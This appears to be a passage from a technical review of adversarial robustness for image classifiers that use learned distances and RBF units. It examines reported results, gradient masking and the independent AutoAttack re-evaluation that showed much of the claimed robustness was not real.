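For each class in a training batch, the loss compares the mean m and covariance S of the features with the target mean μ. With d features, the main term is

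−log det S − d + tr(S) + ‖m − μ‖²

which is twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If one feature has the right mean but variance v, it contributes v − 1 − log v. This is 0 for v = 1, 1.61 for v = 4 and 3.62 for v = 0.01, so the loss penalises features that are too compact as well as features that are too spread out. It also avoids the cancellation that Huang found with batch covariances, because it measures distances with the fixed target covariance.

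Ali and colleagues add a loss term for the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. At their chosen weight, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 79.33% to 82.97%. As published, though, the term keeps decreasing as the kurtosis drops below 3, the Gaussian value, so it favours tails lighter than the target's.

Estimating S is difficult when there are many classes. Ali and colleagues generally use batches of 200 images, which for CIFAR-100 means about two images per class. The determinant of a full covariance matrix would then be zero and its logarithm infinite, so the calculation needs a simplification, such as using only the variances.

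The network assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre, which here is the class with the largest feature. With a large network, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.19%, compared with 95.78% for ordinary cross-entropy. Ali and colleagues report about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.04, while the other methods they tested did no better than guessing.

That PGD attack took only five steps. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, reduced accuracy to about 58% at half the limit, compared with 22% for cross-entropy. An attack without access to the gradients should normally do less damage than one with it, so this pattern can be a sign of gradient masking, but the two tests may have used different networks.

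### What forced compactness may cost

Equal distances between all classes may be unrealistic. Pang, Du and Zhu's 2018 visualisation of CIFAR-10 features shows cats and dogs close together, even though the targets were equally spaced. The 2019 paper acknowledges that fixed targets ignore relations between classes and may be too hard to reach on difficult tasks such as ImageNet. It proposes letting the centres move, with a penalty for moving, or arranging them in a hierarchy that places related classes closer together, but leaves the experiments to future work.

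Compact features may also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without the older center loss. Ray took features from two layers, scaled them to unit length, and computed Mahalanobis distances with a tied covariance. A small network, trained on normal images, random noise and house numbers, then combined the smallest distance with two other measures of uncertainty. Ray excluded those house numbers from the final test.

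| | With center loss | Without center loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 93.40% | 93.11% |
| AUROC, house numbers | 91.63% | 93.72% |
| AUROC, 50 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 89.55% | 90.79% |
| AUROC, random noise | 99.80% | 100.00% |
| Average AUROC | 93.66% | 94.83% |

The center loss raised the ratio of between-class to within-class distance from 2.5 to 7.5 and slightly improved accuracy, but detection got worse on all three datasets. The difference is only 1.17 points, though, and comes from one training run of each version. Over five runs with the center loss, the average AUROC ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. The single run without it was better than all five, but Ray did not repeat that version, so its variation is unknown.

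Ray suggests that tight clusters leave less room between classes for unfamiliar inputs or make the covariance matrix harder to invert reliably. The experiment tests neither explanation. Alternatively, a loss that pulls each class towards a point may suppress the kind of variation that Kamoi and Kobayashi found useful for detection but not for classification.

The study is only indirect evidence against a fixed simplex, because its centres were trainable and its loss still included cross-entropy. Ray also cites research in which compact features improve detection. Some of that research builds on neural collapse, in which the features of each class in an ordinary softmax network tend to gather at the class mean late in training, and the means form a simplex. If ordinary training already tends towards this arrangement and still produces networks that are easy to fool, the arrangement alone is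 unlikely to make a network robust.

Lee and colleagues accept variation within a class as a property of the data and fit the distance to it, whereas Pang, Du and Zhu train the network to remove whatever does not fit a simple distance chosen in advance. Removing this variation is reasonable if only the class label matters, but a detector may need some of what the network discards. Robustness depends largely on whether attacks move features in the directions in which clean images vary. If attacks mostly move them in other directions, neither approach will offer much protection.

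## How did networks with learned distances fare under attack, and were the attacks strong enough?

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues and Habib Zadeh and colleagues each attacked the networks they had trained with learned distances, and both groups reported large gains in robustness. But in a later independent test of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' method, the network misclassified every attacked image. The group had run several checks meant to catch such a failure, but the checks missed it.

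### Results on handwritten digits

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues compared a three-layer convolutional network for MNIST with a version that adds their RBF blocks, which compute responses with a learned matrix and pass them on alongside the original features. The table gives the accuracy of both versions. The perturbation limits are in the L-infinity norm, for pixel values between 0 and 1, and 0.3 is almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255 for small colour images.

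| Attack | Limit | Steps | Plain network | With RBF blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| FGSM | 0.3 | 1 | 9.7% | 85.8% |
| BIM | 0.3 | 5 | 0.7% | 78.9% |
| Momentum attack | 0.3 | 10 | 0.5% | 64.3% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 40 | 13.7% | 81.6% |
| SPSA | 0.3 | not stated | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| CW | none | 50 | 18.1% | 98.8% |
| Random Gaussian noise | 20, unit not stated | – | 72.3% | 75.1% |

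The momentum attack works like BIM, but each step also follows the directions of earlier steps, which helps it get past places where the gradient is weak or erratic. It was the most effective attack on both networks. SPSA uses only the network's outputs.

The blocks did not reduce clean accuracy, and they made the classes more compact. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are tight and well separated, rose from 0.26 to 0.43. This is consistent with the intended mechanism, but Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues measured the score on clean images, not attacked ones.

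Most of these attacks ran for few steps. The strongest took ten, and BIM took five. PGD was the only gradient attack with a fixed perturbation limit and a reasonable number of steps, but its limit was a third of the others'. Tripling the limit should help an attacker a great deal, yet BIM at 0.3 left accuracy only 2.7 points lower than PGD at 0.1. This suggests five steps were far too few to make full use of the larger limit.

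The comparison also omits the most important baseline, adversarial training. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues took several of their rival methods from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), but left out the 88.79% accuracy it gives for adversarial training on attacked MNIST images. They object that adversarial training takes longer, that defenders do not know which attack to train against, and that the resulting networks remain vulnerable to perturbations measured in other ways. These are reasons to want an alternative, but readers still need the figure to judge whether 64.3% is good. Two of the methods they did list, which round each pixel to black or white, scored higher than theirs under the momentum attack, at 70% and 85%.

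### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

In the chest X-ray experiment, the network classified images as showing any of 14 diseases or none. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained on 90,000 images but attacked only 200, of which 107 showed no disease. A five-step L-infinity attack reduced the plain network's accuracy from 74% to zero. With RBF blocks, accuracy was 74% on clean images and 65% under attack. Feature squeezing, which stores pixel values with fewer bits, reached 54%.

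Feature squeezing is a weak baseline here because its accuracy on clean X-rays was only 57%, and always answering "no disease" would score 53.5%. With only 200 images, sampling error alone puts the 65% in a range of roughly 58% to 72%. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also do not state the perturbation limit for this test.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues attacked two segmentation networks, U-Net and V-Net, on 150 photographs of skin lesions. The networks had to mark which pixels belong to the lesion. The attack was dense adversary generation, an iterative method designed to make the network mislabel many pixels at once. The Dice score compares the marked area with a reference outline. It is twice the area of their overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1.

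| Network and defence | Clean | 10 iterations | 30 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, no defence | 0.774 | 0.559 | 0.440 |
| U-Net, adversarial training | 0.670 | 0.701 | 0.670 |
| U-Net, RBF blocks | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.725 |
| V-Net, no defence | 0.807 | 0.532 | 0.387 |
| V-Net, adversarial training | 0.792 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| V-Net, RBF blocks | 0.821 | 0.738 | 0.694 |

The RBF blocks had the best score in five of the six comparisons. The exception was V-Net after 30 iterations, where adversarial training scored 0.711 and the blocks 0.694. That difference is about as large as the standard error of either score. But between 10 and 30 iterations, the score of the V-Net with RBF blocks fell by 0.044 while that of the adversarially trained V-Net hardly changed, so a longer attack might have widened the gap.

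The adversarially trained U-Net scored 0.10 lower than the plain network on clean images, and ten iterations of attack raised its score. The paper measures every drop from the plain network's clean score, so it still lists a 9.44% drop for the adversarially trained one. Something probably went wrong in training that network, so the blocks' large lead on U-Net is weak evidence that they beat adversarial training.

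### Deep-RBF networks with rejection

Habib Zadeh and colleagues use a learned distance for each class in the last layer and reject an input that is too far from every class. They attacked the first 100 MNIST test images with the default settings of Foolbox, a library of attacks. For each image, they targeted all nine wrong classes, one at a time.

The table shows how many of the nine targets the attacks reached on average. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel in the iterative attack. "Noise" means the training images had random noise added. The percentages are the clean accuracy remaining after rejection.

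| Network | One-step attack | Iterative attack | Distortion, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.050 |
| Plain, noise | 2.18 | 1.16 | 0.102 |
| Deep-RBF, soft loss, 98% | 0.97 | 4.86 | 0.169 |
| Deep-RBF, hinge loss, 98% | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.175 |
| Deep-RBF, hinge loss, noise, 98% | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.213 |
| Deep-RBF, hinge loss, noise, 95% | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.230 |

When the networks were trained without noise, the iterative attack reached about four times as many wrong classes on the deep-RBF networks as on the plain one, but needed more than three times the distortion. Habib Zadeh and colleagues did not fix a common perturbation limit, so neither figure can be converted into a robust accuracy. One network may be harder to fool than another at a small limit but easier at a large one.

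Training noise removed most of these successes, but on the plain network the number of targets rose slightly and the distortion doubled. Habib Zadeh and colleagues think the noise acts as a regulariser. It may also fill empty parts of the input space with training examples, which would help a network that rejects inputs far from its training data.

The iterative attack may have been too weak, since it reached only about one target in nine even on the plain network, which had no defence. L-BFGS, an older attack that uses a general-purpose optimiser to look for a small change, often reached the chosen target on all the networks. It needed an average distortion of 0.049 on the plain network and 0.072 on the deep-RBF network with the hinge loss. When both were trained with noise, the figures were 0.075 and 0.116. By this measure, the learned distances forced an attacker to make changes about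 50% larger, a useful gain but much smaller than the success rates suggest.

L-BFGS and the iterative attack needed the same average distortion on the plain network, but on the deep-RBF network the iterative attack needed more than twice as much as L-BFGS (0.175 against 0.072). The comparison is rough because the averages cover different sets of successful attacks, but it suggests that the iterative attack searched the deep-RBF network inefficiently.

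Habib Zadeh and colleagues argue that L-BFGS often changes an image so much that it starts to look like the target digit. Some of these images might fool a person too, in which case the network has not made an error. They support this with a handful of pictures, without asking people to label them.

Habib Zadeh and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks, which lower the score of the correct class. The system rejected most of the resulting images, and the researchers counted these as failed attacks. But an attack that only moves features away from the correct centre is not designed to bring them close to a wrong one. An attacker who knows about the rejection would try to bring the distance to a wrong class below the threshold. An attacker who only wants to prevent the system from giving an answer succeeds whenever it rejects an image.

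Another claim is that the network has extremely low confidence when an attack fools it. For the hinge loss and the one-step attack, average confidence was more than 10¹¹⁶ times higher on clean images than on successful adversarial ones. This ratio may only reflect where the attack stopped. With λ = 550, the rejection threshold is at a distance of about 275, where the confidence is e⁻²⁷⁵, or about 10⁻¹¹⁹. An attack that stops as soon as the network accepts the image will therefore end near that confidence, even if continuing would have raised it. The iterative attack produced a ratio of only 207, so at least some of its images had far higher confidence.

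Adversarial images made for the plain network seldom fooled the deep-RBF network. None of the images from the iterative attack fooled the version with 98% clean accuracy, which rejected 3.9% of them. This is not strong evidence of robustness, because the attack makes changes just large enough to fool the network it targets. Few such images transferred even between two plain networks, one trained with noise and one without: 1.9% in one direction and 14.6% in the other.

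### How an exponential unit can starve an attack

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) points out that a defender can mask gradients without intending to or noticing. RBF units may well mask gradients, since their response flattens out away from the centre.

Take a unit whose response is exp(−d²), where d is the distance to its centre. The size of its slope is

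2d exp(−d²)

At d = 0.7, close to where the curve is steepest, the slope is 0.86. At d = 3 it is 0.0007, more than a thousand times smaller. Suppose an attacker could fool the network by moving the features from d = 3 to d = 0.7, which would raise the response from 0.0001 to 0.61. A straight-line estimate from the gradient at d = 3 predicts a rise of only 0.0017, because the curve is much steeper closer to the centre. Beyond a distance of about 10, the response rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the gradient is exactly zero.

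Small gradients hinder some attacks more than others. L-infinity attacks such as PGD usually use only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so dividing the whole gradient by a thousand would not change their steps. They fail when the entries round to zero, or when the useful part of the gradient is so small that less useful parts determine the sign. CW is more sensitive to the gradient's size because it minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty for failing to fool the network. If the gradient of the penalty is tiny and its weight is not large enough to compensate, the best step is to shrink the perturbation, so the image stays close to the original.

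In the blocks of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, the original features bypass the exponential, which gives an attack another path. This path may not prevent gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports extreme gradient masking in networks with a fully differentiable front end and a skip connection, which is the same kind of path. According to the paper, researchers usually associate masking with other designs, such as those with components that have no gradient or act at random.

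The softmax at the end of the network can saturate in the same way. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the input is

(p_y − 1)∇s_y + sum over wrong classes i of p_i ∇s_i

where s_i is the score of class i before the softmax, p_i is its probability and y is the correct class. When p_y is close to 1, every coefficient is close to 0. If the correct score exceeds all others by 110, each wrong class has a probability of about e⁻¹¹⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can cause this without changing a single prediction.

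*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* describes a CIFAR-10 network for which nearly all entries of the gradient were zero. An improved version of PGD left the network's accuracy at 79.7% when it used the cross-entropy loss, but reduced it to 41.2% with a different loss. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing the cross-entropy also made the attack much more effective.

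### What the four checks could show

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues knew that gradient masking had undermined other defences, so they ran four checks for it, based on symptoms described in the 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. Their defence passed, and they concluded that masking did not explain their results. Although a failed check would have been strong evidence of masking, passing all four does not rule it out.

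**Iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks.** If they do not, the gradient is probably misleading after the first step. The MNIST results pass this test, since accuracy was 85.8% under FGSM, 78.9% under BIM and 64.3% under the momentum attack. This shows that the extra steps helped, but they might have helped far more with an informative gradient.

**White-box attacks should do more damage than black-box attacks.** For this check, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues cite the skin-lesion experiment, in which they tested adversarial images made on one network against another. The table compares the most damaging of these transferred attacks with the direct attacks.

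| Network | Direct, 10 iterations | Direct, 30 iterations | Best transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, no defence | 0.559 | 0.440 | 0.728 |
| V-Net, no defence | 0.532 | 0.387 | 0.636 |
| U-Net, RBF blocks | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.734 |
| V-Net, RBF blocks | 0.738 | 0.694 | 0.721 |

Direct attacks were far stronger than transferred ones on the undefended networks. On the networks with blocks, the transferred attack did more damage than a direct attack with ten iterations and slightly less than one with thirty. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues do not say how many iterations they used to make the transferred images. If they used ten, the networks with blocks failed this check.

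**Attacks should succeed more often when the limit on distortion is raised.** If accuracy levels off or rises instead, the attack is missing errors that must exist. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report that success increased steadily with distortion. This rules out only severe masking, because even an inefficient attack improves with a larger limit. A stricter check removes the limit and requires accuracy to fall to zero. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats failing this check as a sign of masking, and found that Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, fails it.

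**The defence should also withstand attacks that do not use gradients.** As evidence that it does, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues cite the results for random noise and SPSA. Random noise is a weak test because it is not chosen to cause errors, and the blocks improved accuracy under noise by less than three points.

The SPSA results are more revealing and suggest instead that the blocks hampered gradient-based attacks in particular. On the plain network, SPSA was much weaker than BIM at the same limit, leaving 32.0% accuracy compared with BIM's 0.7%. On the network with blocks, SPSA was stronger, leaving 70.9% compared with BIM's 78.9%. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, white-box attacks should outperform SPSA when gradients are not masked. On the network with blocks, the momentum attack still did, but BIM and FGSM did not.

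### Why 98.8% is too good

The CW result, which looks like the best in the MNIST table, is the clearest sign that the attacks may have been too weak. CW searches for a small change that causes an error, but it sets no fixed limit on distortion. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a 3 with a picture of an 8, so a CW attack that works properly should fool almost any classifier on almost every image. The average distortion would therefore be more informative, but Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues do not report it.

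With the blocks, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.8%. The attack most likely did not converge within its 50 iterations, although the paper does not show this directly. It is also possible that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues discarded large perturbations without saying so. In either case, the 98.8% figure does not measure robustness.

Two other results in the same table support this inference. The undefended network kept 18.1% accuracy under CW but only 0.5% under the momentum attack, even though the momentum attack could change each pixel only by a limited amount. CW was therefore too weak even against a network with no defence. Random noise also caused the network with blocks to misclassify about a quarter of the images, and an attack that can make any change should find at least as many errors as random noise does.

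### The independent test

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness*, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks designed to work without tuning for each defence. An image counts as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far. One of them uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, which is based on the scores before the softmax:

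−(correct score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the scores are 100, 40 and 20 and the first class is correct, this loss is −60/80 = −0.75. Dividing all the scores by ten doesn't change the loss, but it raises the probability of the second class from about 10⁻²⁶ to 0.0025, which makes the cross-entropy gradient much larger. The new loss therefore still works when large scores make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

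The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack, using up to 5,000 queries to the network.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to the RBF-block network on MNIST at the limit of 0.3. The original paper reported 64.25% under its strongest attack at the same limit.

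| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.86% |
| Adaptive PGD, cross-entropy | 30.50% |
| Adaptive PGD, difference of logits ratio | 0.00% |
| FAB | 0.01% |
| AutoAttack, all four combined | 0.00% |

Even with cross-entropy, the better PGD halved the reported accuracy. Changing the loss removed most of the remaining robustness, as one would expect if saturation had hidden the errors. Croce and Hein also found that, with cross-entropy, ordinary PGD with a fixed step of twice the perturbation limit did better on this network than their adaptive version. Such an attack jumps across the allowed region at every step, and they compare it to an informed random search. Its better performance suggests that the loss surface was unsuitable for following gradients.

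The network in this test was a retrained version of the original, according to *AutoAttack*, the attack's public code and results page (Croce and Hein, 2020). Its clean accuracy was about half a point lower than in the original paper. Small differences in training could explain a few points of robust accuracy, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 64% to zero. The test covers only MNIST, so the medical results are neither confirmed nor refuted. It is still hard to put much trust in them, because they rely on the same kind of block and on similarly short attacks.

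An adversarially trained network from 2018 kept 88.50% accuracy in the same test, close to the originally reported 89.62%. Croce and Hein also report results for two methods from earlier sections that shape distances in feature space and use adversarial training. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255.

| Method | Reported | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 47.04% | 44.04% |
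| Triplet loss with adversarial training (Mao and colleagues) | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss with adversarial training (Pang and colleagues) | 55.0% | 43.48% |

The triplet loss kept its advantage of about three points over adversarial training, with the same network architecture. The fixed centres lost theirs, though Pang and colleagues used a smaller network. Without adversarial training, neither the centre loss nor the RBF blocks had any robust accuracy left. So a distance-based loss can add a little to adversarial training, but the robustness that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues and Pang and colleagues reported without it was not real.

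### RBF units on image patches

A related defence, RBF-CNN, has been tested on colour images and against an attack designed for it. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations*, place a layer of RBF units in front of an ordinary convolutional network. Each unit uses Euclidean distance and has its own width, so there is no learned matrix.

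1. Cut the image into overlapping patches of 3 × 3 pixels.
2. Compare each patch with a set of typical patches, 24 for MNIST and 232 for CIFAR-10. A clustering algorithm learns these from clean images, separately from the classifier.
3. Replace the patch with a weighted average of the typical patches, giving the most similar ones the most weight and adding random noise.
4. Average the patches where they overlap to rebuild the image.
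5. Classify the rebuilt image. Repeat with new noise, and average ten predictions.

A small perturbation changes the distances only slightly, so the rebuilt image should hardly change. Nandy and colleagues tested one network trained on clean images and another trained with both added noise and stored PGD perturbations. Computing these perturbations only once during training makes the method more than seven times faster than ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

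They also designed an adaptive attack. It uses the unchanged network for predictions but computes gradients through a noise-free version of the rebuilding step, and it averages over 50 random draws. Perturbations are limited to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST, clean training | MNIST, augmented training | CIFAR-10, clean training | CIFAR-10, augmented training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
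| None | 99.6% | 99.5% | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| PGD | 78.3% | 94.9% | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| PGD transferred from a plain network | 39.6% | 90.5% | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| CW | 83.1% | 91.1% | 46.6% | 46.2% |
| Adaptive attack | 39.4% | 88.4% | 47.2% | 49.8% |

The first column shows why an adaptive attack is necessary. Accuracy was 78.3% under ordinary PGD but only 39.6% on PGD images made for a completely different network, a clear sign that the gradients were misleading. The adaptive attack was about as effective as the transferred one. Nandy and colleagues argue that their gradients are not masked, since a picture of them shows recognisable shapes, but this is weaker evidence than the failure of the white-box attack.

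On MNIST, adding perturbed images to the training data raised accuracy under the adaptive attack from 39.4% to 88.4%, about the same as with adversarial training. These images therefore account for more of the robustness than the RBF layer does.

On CIFAR-10, RBF-CNN scored about as well as adversarial training, but much of this depended on the random noise. Accuracy under CW fell from 46.2% to 20.9% when the noise was switched off. The noise may blur real perturbations, or it may only make them harder for the attack to find. The adaptive attack was weaker than CW on CIFAR-10, so it was probably not the strongest attack possible, and Nandy and colleagues did not report an adaptive version of CW. Their final figure was the accuracy under the single most damaging attack. Counting an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds, as AutoAttack does, would give the same figure or a lower one.

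### What later standards require

The failure of the RBF blocks was typical for its time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown that seven of nine recent defences relied on obfuscated gradients and were vulnerable, as Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues point out. Croce and Hein later tested 49 models without random components. Robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the reported value for 13 of them, and more than 30 points below for eight.

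Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for testing defences in 2019. As *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) summarises them, researchers should be sceptical of their own results, use strong attacks that take account of the defence, and measure how much effort an attacker needs to break it. Croce and Hein observe that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines sometimes failed, because they still had to tune the attacks for each new defence. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack, which needs no such tuning, as a minimum test.

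AutoAttack remains a minimum test because its attacks are fixed. In 2021, Yao, Bielik and colleagues wrote a program that assembles attacks from reusable parts and searches for the combination that works best on a given defence. It outperformed AutoAttack on 24 defences. In extra checks reported in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), a black-box attack did more damage to two defences, CAAA and SODEF, than AutoAttack's white-box attacks did, which exposed gradient masking. More attack steps and restarts lowered SODEF's accuracy by about a further 9%, but made little difference to the other methods.

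An attack on a learned distance can avoid the exponential. If the network picks the nearest class, the attacker can maximise the distance to the correct centre minus the distance to the nearest wrong one. At d = 3, the slope of the squared distance d² is 6, whereas the slope of exp(−d²) is about 0.0007 in magnitude. If the network also rejects distant inputs, the attacker must also bring the distance to the wrong centre below the rejection threshold.

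Attacking the blocks of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues requires a different approach, because their centres do not represent classes. An attacker could keep the exponential when computing the prediction but use a function that decays more slowly when computing the gradient. De Alfaro used the same trick to train his RBF-type networks. A false derivative that helps a network learn despite flat responses can probably help an attacker too.

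### Current robust accuracy

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched the RobustBench leaderboard in 2020. They explain in *RobustBench* that they created it because evaluation errors so often made defences look better than they were. According to a copy of its rules on Ecosyste.ms, the leaderboard accepts only defences that have generally non-zero gradients, make predictions without randomness, and do not run an optimisation procedure for each input. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without improving robustness much. The random noise in RBF-CNN would exclude it, and networks with saturated RBF units could fail the gradient rule.

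Croce and Hein collected CIFAR-10 results up to late 2020. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the best model trained with extra data had a robust accuracy of 65.88%, and the best without it had 57.20%. The triplet network of Mao and colleagues ranked 27th of 44. On MNIST, at a limit of 0.3, the best model had a robust accuracy of 96.34%, and the RBF-block network was last with 0.00%.

RobustBench has since replaced these lists. In its CIFAR-10 ranking of April 2026, a model with a robust accuracy of 60.27% ranked only 32nd. The models just below it include one from 2019 with 59.53%, which led the field when AutoAttack appeared. Most methods around these ranks are forms of adversarial training, often with additional images. One uses 10 million synthetic images and another uses 100 million.

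## Does a learned matrix add anything to a network that already has linear layers?

The attack results are for whole networks, so they do not isolate the learned matrix's contribution. The matrix may have contributed nothing, because a linear layer can have mathematically the same effect, and nearly every network already has linear layers.

### How a linear layer absorbs the matrix

Suppose that the last layer before the distance is linear. Its features are then z = Wh + b, where h is the output of the layer below. Since M = LLᵀ,

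D(z, c) = ‖Lᵀz − Lᵀc‖²

Lᵀz − Lᵀc = (LᵀW)h + Lᵀb − Lᵀc

A network with weights LᵀW, biases Lᵀb and centres Lᵀc therefore computes the same distances using plain Euclidean distance. It makes the same prediction for every input, so it also has the same adversarial examples. In the two-feature example from the first section, the layer would output (a − 1.6b)/1.2 and b instead of a and b. The argument also holds for convolutional layers, because Lᵀ acts on the features at each position separately, and it still holds when each centre has its own width.

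Learning a Mahalanobis matrix is known to be equivalent to adding a linear layer and using Euclidean distance. *Cross-Domain Similarity Learning for Face Recognition in Unseen Domains* (2021) notes that a linear layer W placed just before the loss already gives a distance matrix, WᵀW. According to *Spectral, Probabilistic, and Deep Metric Learning* (2022), deep metric learning usually has no separate matrix, and the features the network learns are compared with a fixed distance such as the squared Euclidean. *Constrained Deep Metric Learning for Person Re-identification* (2015) trained a matrix together with a convolutional network, but implemented it as a linear layer without a bias. A learned matrix shared by all centres is therefore one more linear layer, and the objection is that two consecutive linear layers can't represent anything that one can't.

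### Where the argument fails

The argument holds only if all centres share one matrix. If each class has its own, as in the deep-RBF networks of Habib Zadeh and colleagues, no single linear layer can absorb them all. For example, if a single feature z has distance D_A = 4z² to class A and D_B = (z − 3)² to class B, then A is nearer when z is between −3 and 1, and B is nearer on both sides of that interval. If the two classes shared one weight, there would be only one boundary, halfway between their centres.

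A linear layer also cannot absorb the matrix when the feature extractor is frozen, because that layer is no longer trained. Detectors that estimate a covariance after training use a frozen extractor, which explains how a matrix can improve them so much even though a trainable layer could learn the same transformation.

Another exception is a network that also passes the original features to the next layer, as the RBF blocks of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues do. Replacing W with LᵀW then changes the features that layer receives. If the layer is linear and L is invertible, its weights can undo the change. They generally can't if L discards some directions or an activation function comes before the layer.

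The remaining exception is a nonlinearity just before the distance. Suppose a ReLU layer receives a single number h and outputs two features, max(0, h) and max(0, h − 1). If the matrix takes the first feature minus twice the second, and the centre is at zero, the squared distance is 0 at h = 0, 1 at h = 1, and 0 again at h = 2. No ReLU layer followed by Euclidean distance can reproduce this, however many units it has. A unit's output never both rises and falls as h increases, so if every unit matches the centre at h = 0 and h = 2, every unit also matches it at h = 1, and the distance there is 0 instead of 1.

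A linear layer followed by a ReLU can still absorb a diagonal matrix with positive entries, because multiplying a number by a positive factor before or after a ReLU gives the same result. Only the off-diagonal entries of a learned matrix can add something after a ReLU.

Even when the matrix cannot be absorbed exactly into the existing linear layers, a large enough network may approximate the same function with its earlier layers. The matrix can make some functions easier to represent in these cases, but training with it will not necessarily make the network more robust.

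### What training finds

Two networks that can represent the same functions may still end up with different ones. Write P = LᵀW for the combined linear map, and G for the gradient of the loss with respect to P. Gradient descent on P itself, with learning rate η, changes it by −ηG. Gradient descent on L and W separately changes it by approximately

−η (LᵀL G + G WᵀW)

With a single feature and a single input, P is the product of two numbers, l and w, and a gradient step changes P by −ηg(l² + w²). If both numbers are 1, P changes twice as much as it would without the matrix. If both are 0.1, it changes one-fiftieth as much. A separate matrix therefore speeds up learning in directions that already have large weights and slows it in the others. This could help or harm robustness, depending on which directions an attacker can exploit.

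A separate matrix also gives the designer something to constrain. In *Embedding Deep Metric for Person Re-identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2016), the task is to recognise the same pedestrian in photographs from different cameras. Shi and colleagues train the matrix together with the network and add the penalty

(λ/2) ‖M − I‖²

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With λ = 100, M stayed close to the identity and the distance was practically Euclidean. With λ near zero, M gave the directions very different weights, which suited the training images but risked overfitting. The training set had 1,169 people with about ten photographs each, so overfitting was a real danger. Shi and colleagues found that a moderate penalty worked best on separate validation images, and they settled on λ = 0.01.

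So the matrix affected the result even though the network trained along with it. But Shi and colleagues normalise the features just before applying the matrix. If this means scaling each vector to length 1, an earlier linear layer could not have absorbed the matrix. In that case, we can't tell from their experiment how much of the effect came from greater flexibility and how much from different training.

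### The ablation on skin lesions

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes parts of a method to find out what each contributes. They used V-Net on the 150 photographs of skin lesions, under the same attack as in their main experiment. They compared four versions of the RBF block, in which training adjusts the matrix, the widths of the RBF units, both or neither. When the matrix is not learned, it is fixed at the identity. The table gives the mean Dice score and its standard error for each version.

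| Version of V-Net | Clean | 10 iterations | 30 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the block | 0.807 ± 0.019 | 0.532 ± 0.021 | 0.387 ± 0.022 |
| Block, neither learned | 0.800 ± 0.018 | 0.674 ± 0.019 | 0.619 ± 0.019 |
| Block, width learned | 0.772 ± 0.021 | 0.647 ± 0.021 | 0.601 ± 0.022 |
| Block, matrix learned | 0.820 ± 0.016 | 0.701 ± 0.016 | 0.646 ± 0.018 |
| Block, both learned | 0.821 ± 0.018 | 0.738 ± 0.017 | 0.694 ± 0.018 |

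After 30 iterations, the complete block scores 0.308 higher than the network without it. A block with plain Euclidean distance and fixed widths provides 0.232 of this gain, about three quarters, and learning the matrix and widths together adds the rest. After ten iterations, the Euclidean block provides 69% of the gain.

The matrix's share of the remainder depends on the comparison. The next table breaks down the scores after 30 iterations. The standard errors of the differences are calculated assuming that the two scores' errors are independent.

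| Change | Difference in Dice | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Add the block, neither learned | +0.232 | 0.029 |
| Then learn both matrix and width | +0.076 | 0.026 |
| Learn the matrix, width fixed | +0.027 | 0.026 |
| Learn the matrix, width learned | +0.093 | 0.028 |
| Learn the width, matrix fixed | −0.018 | 0.029 |
| Learn the width, matrix learned | +0.049 | 0.025 |

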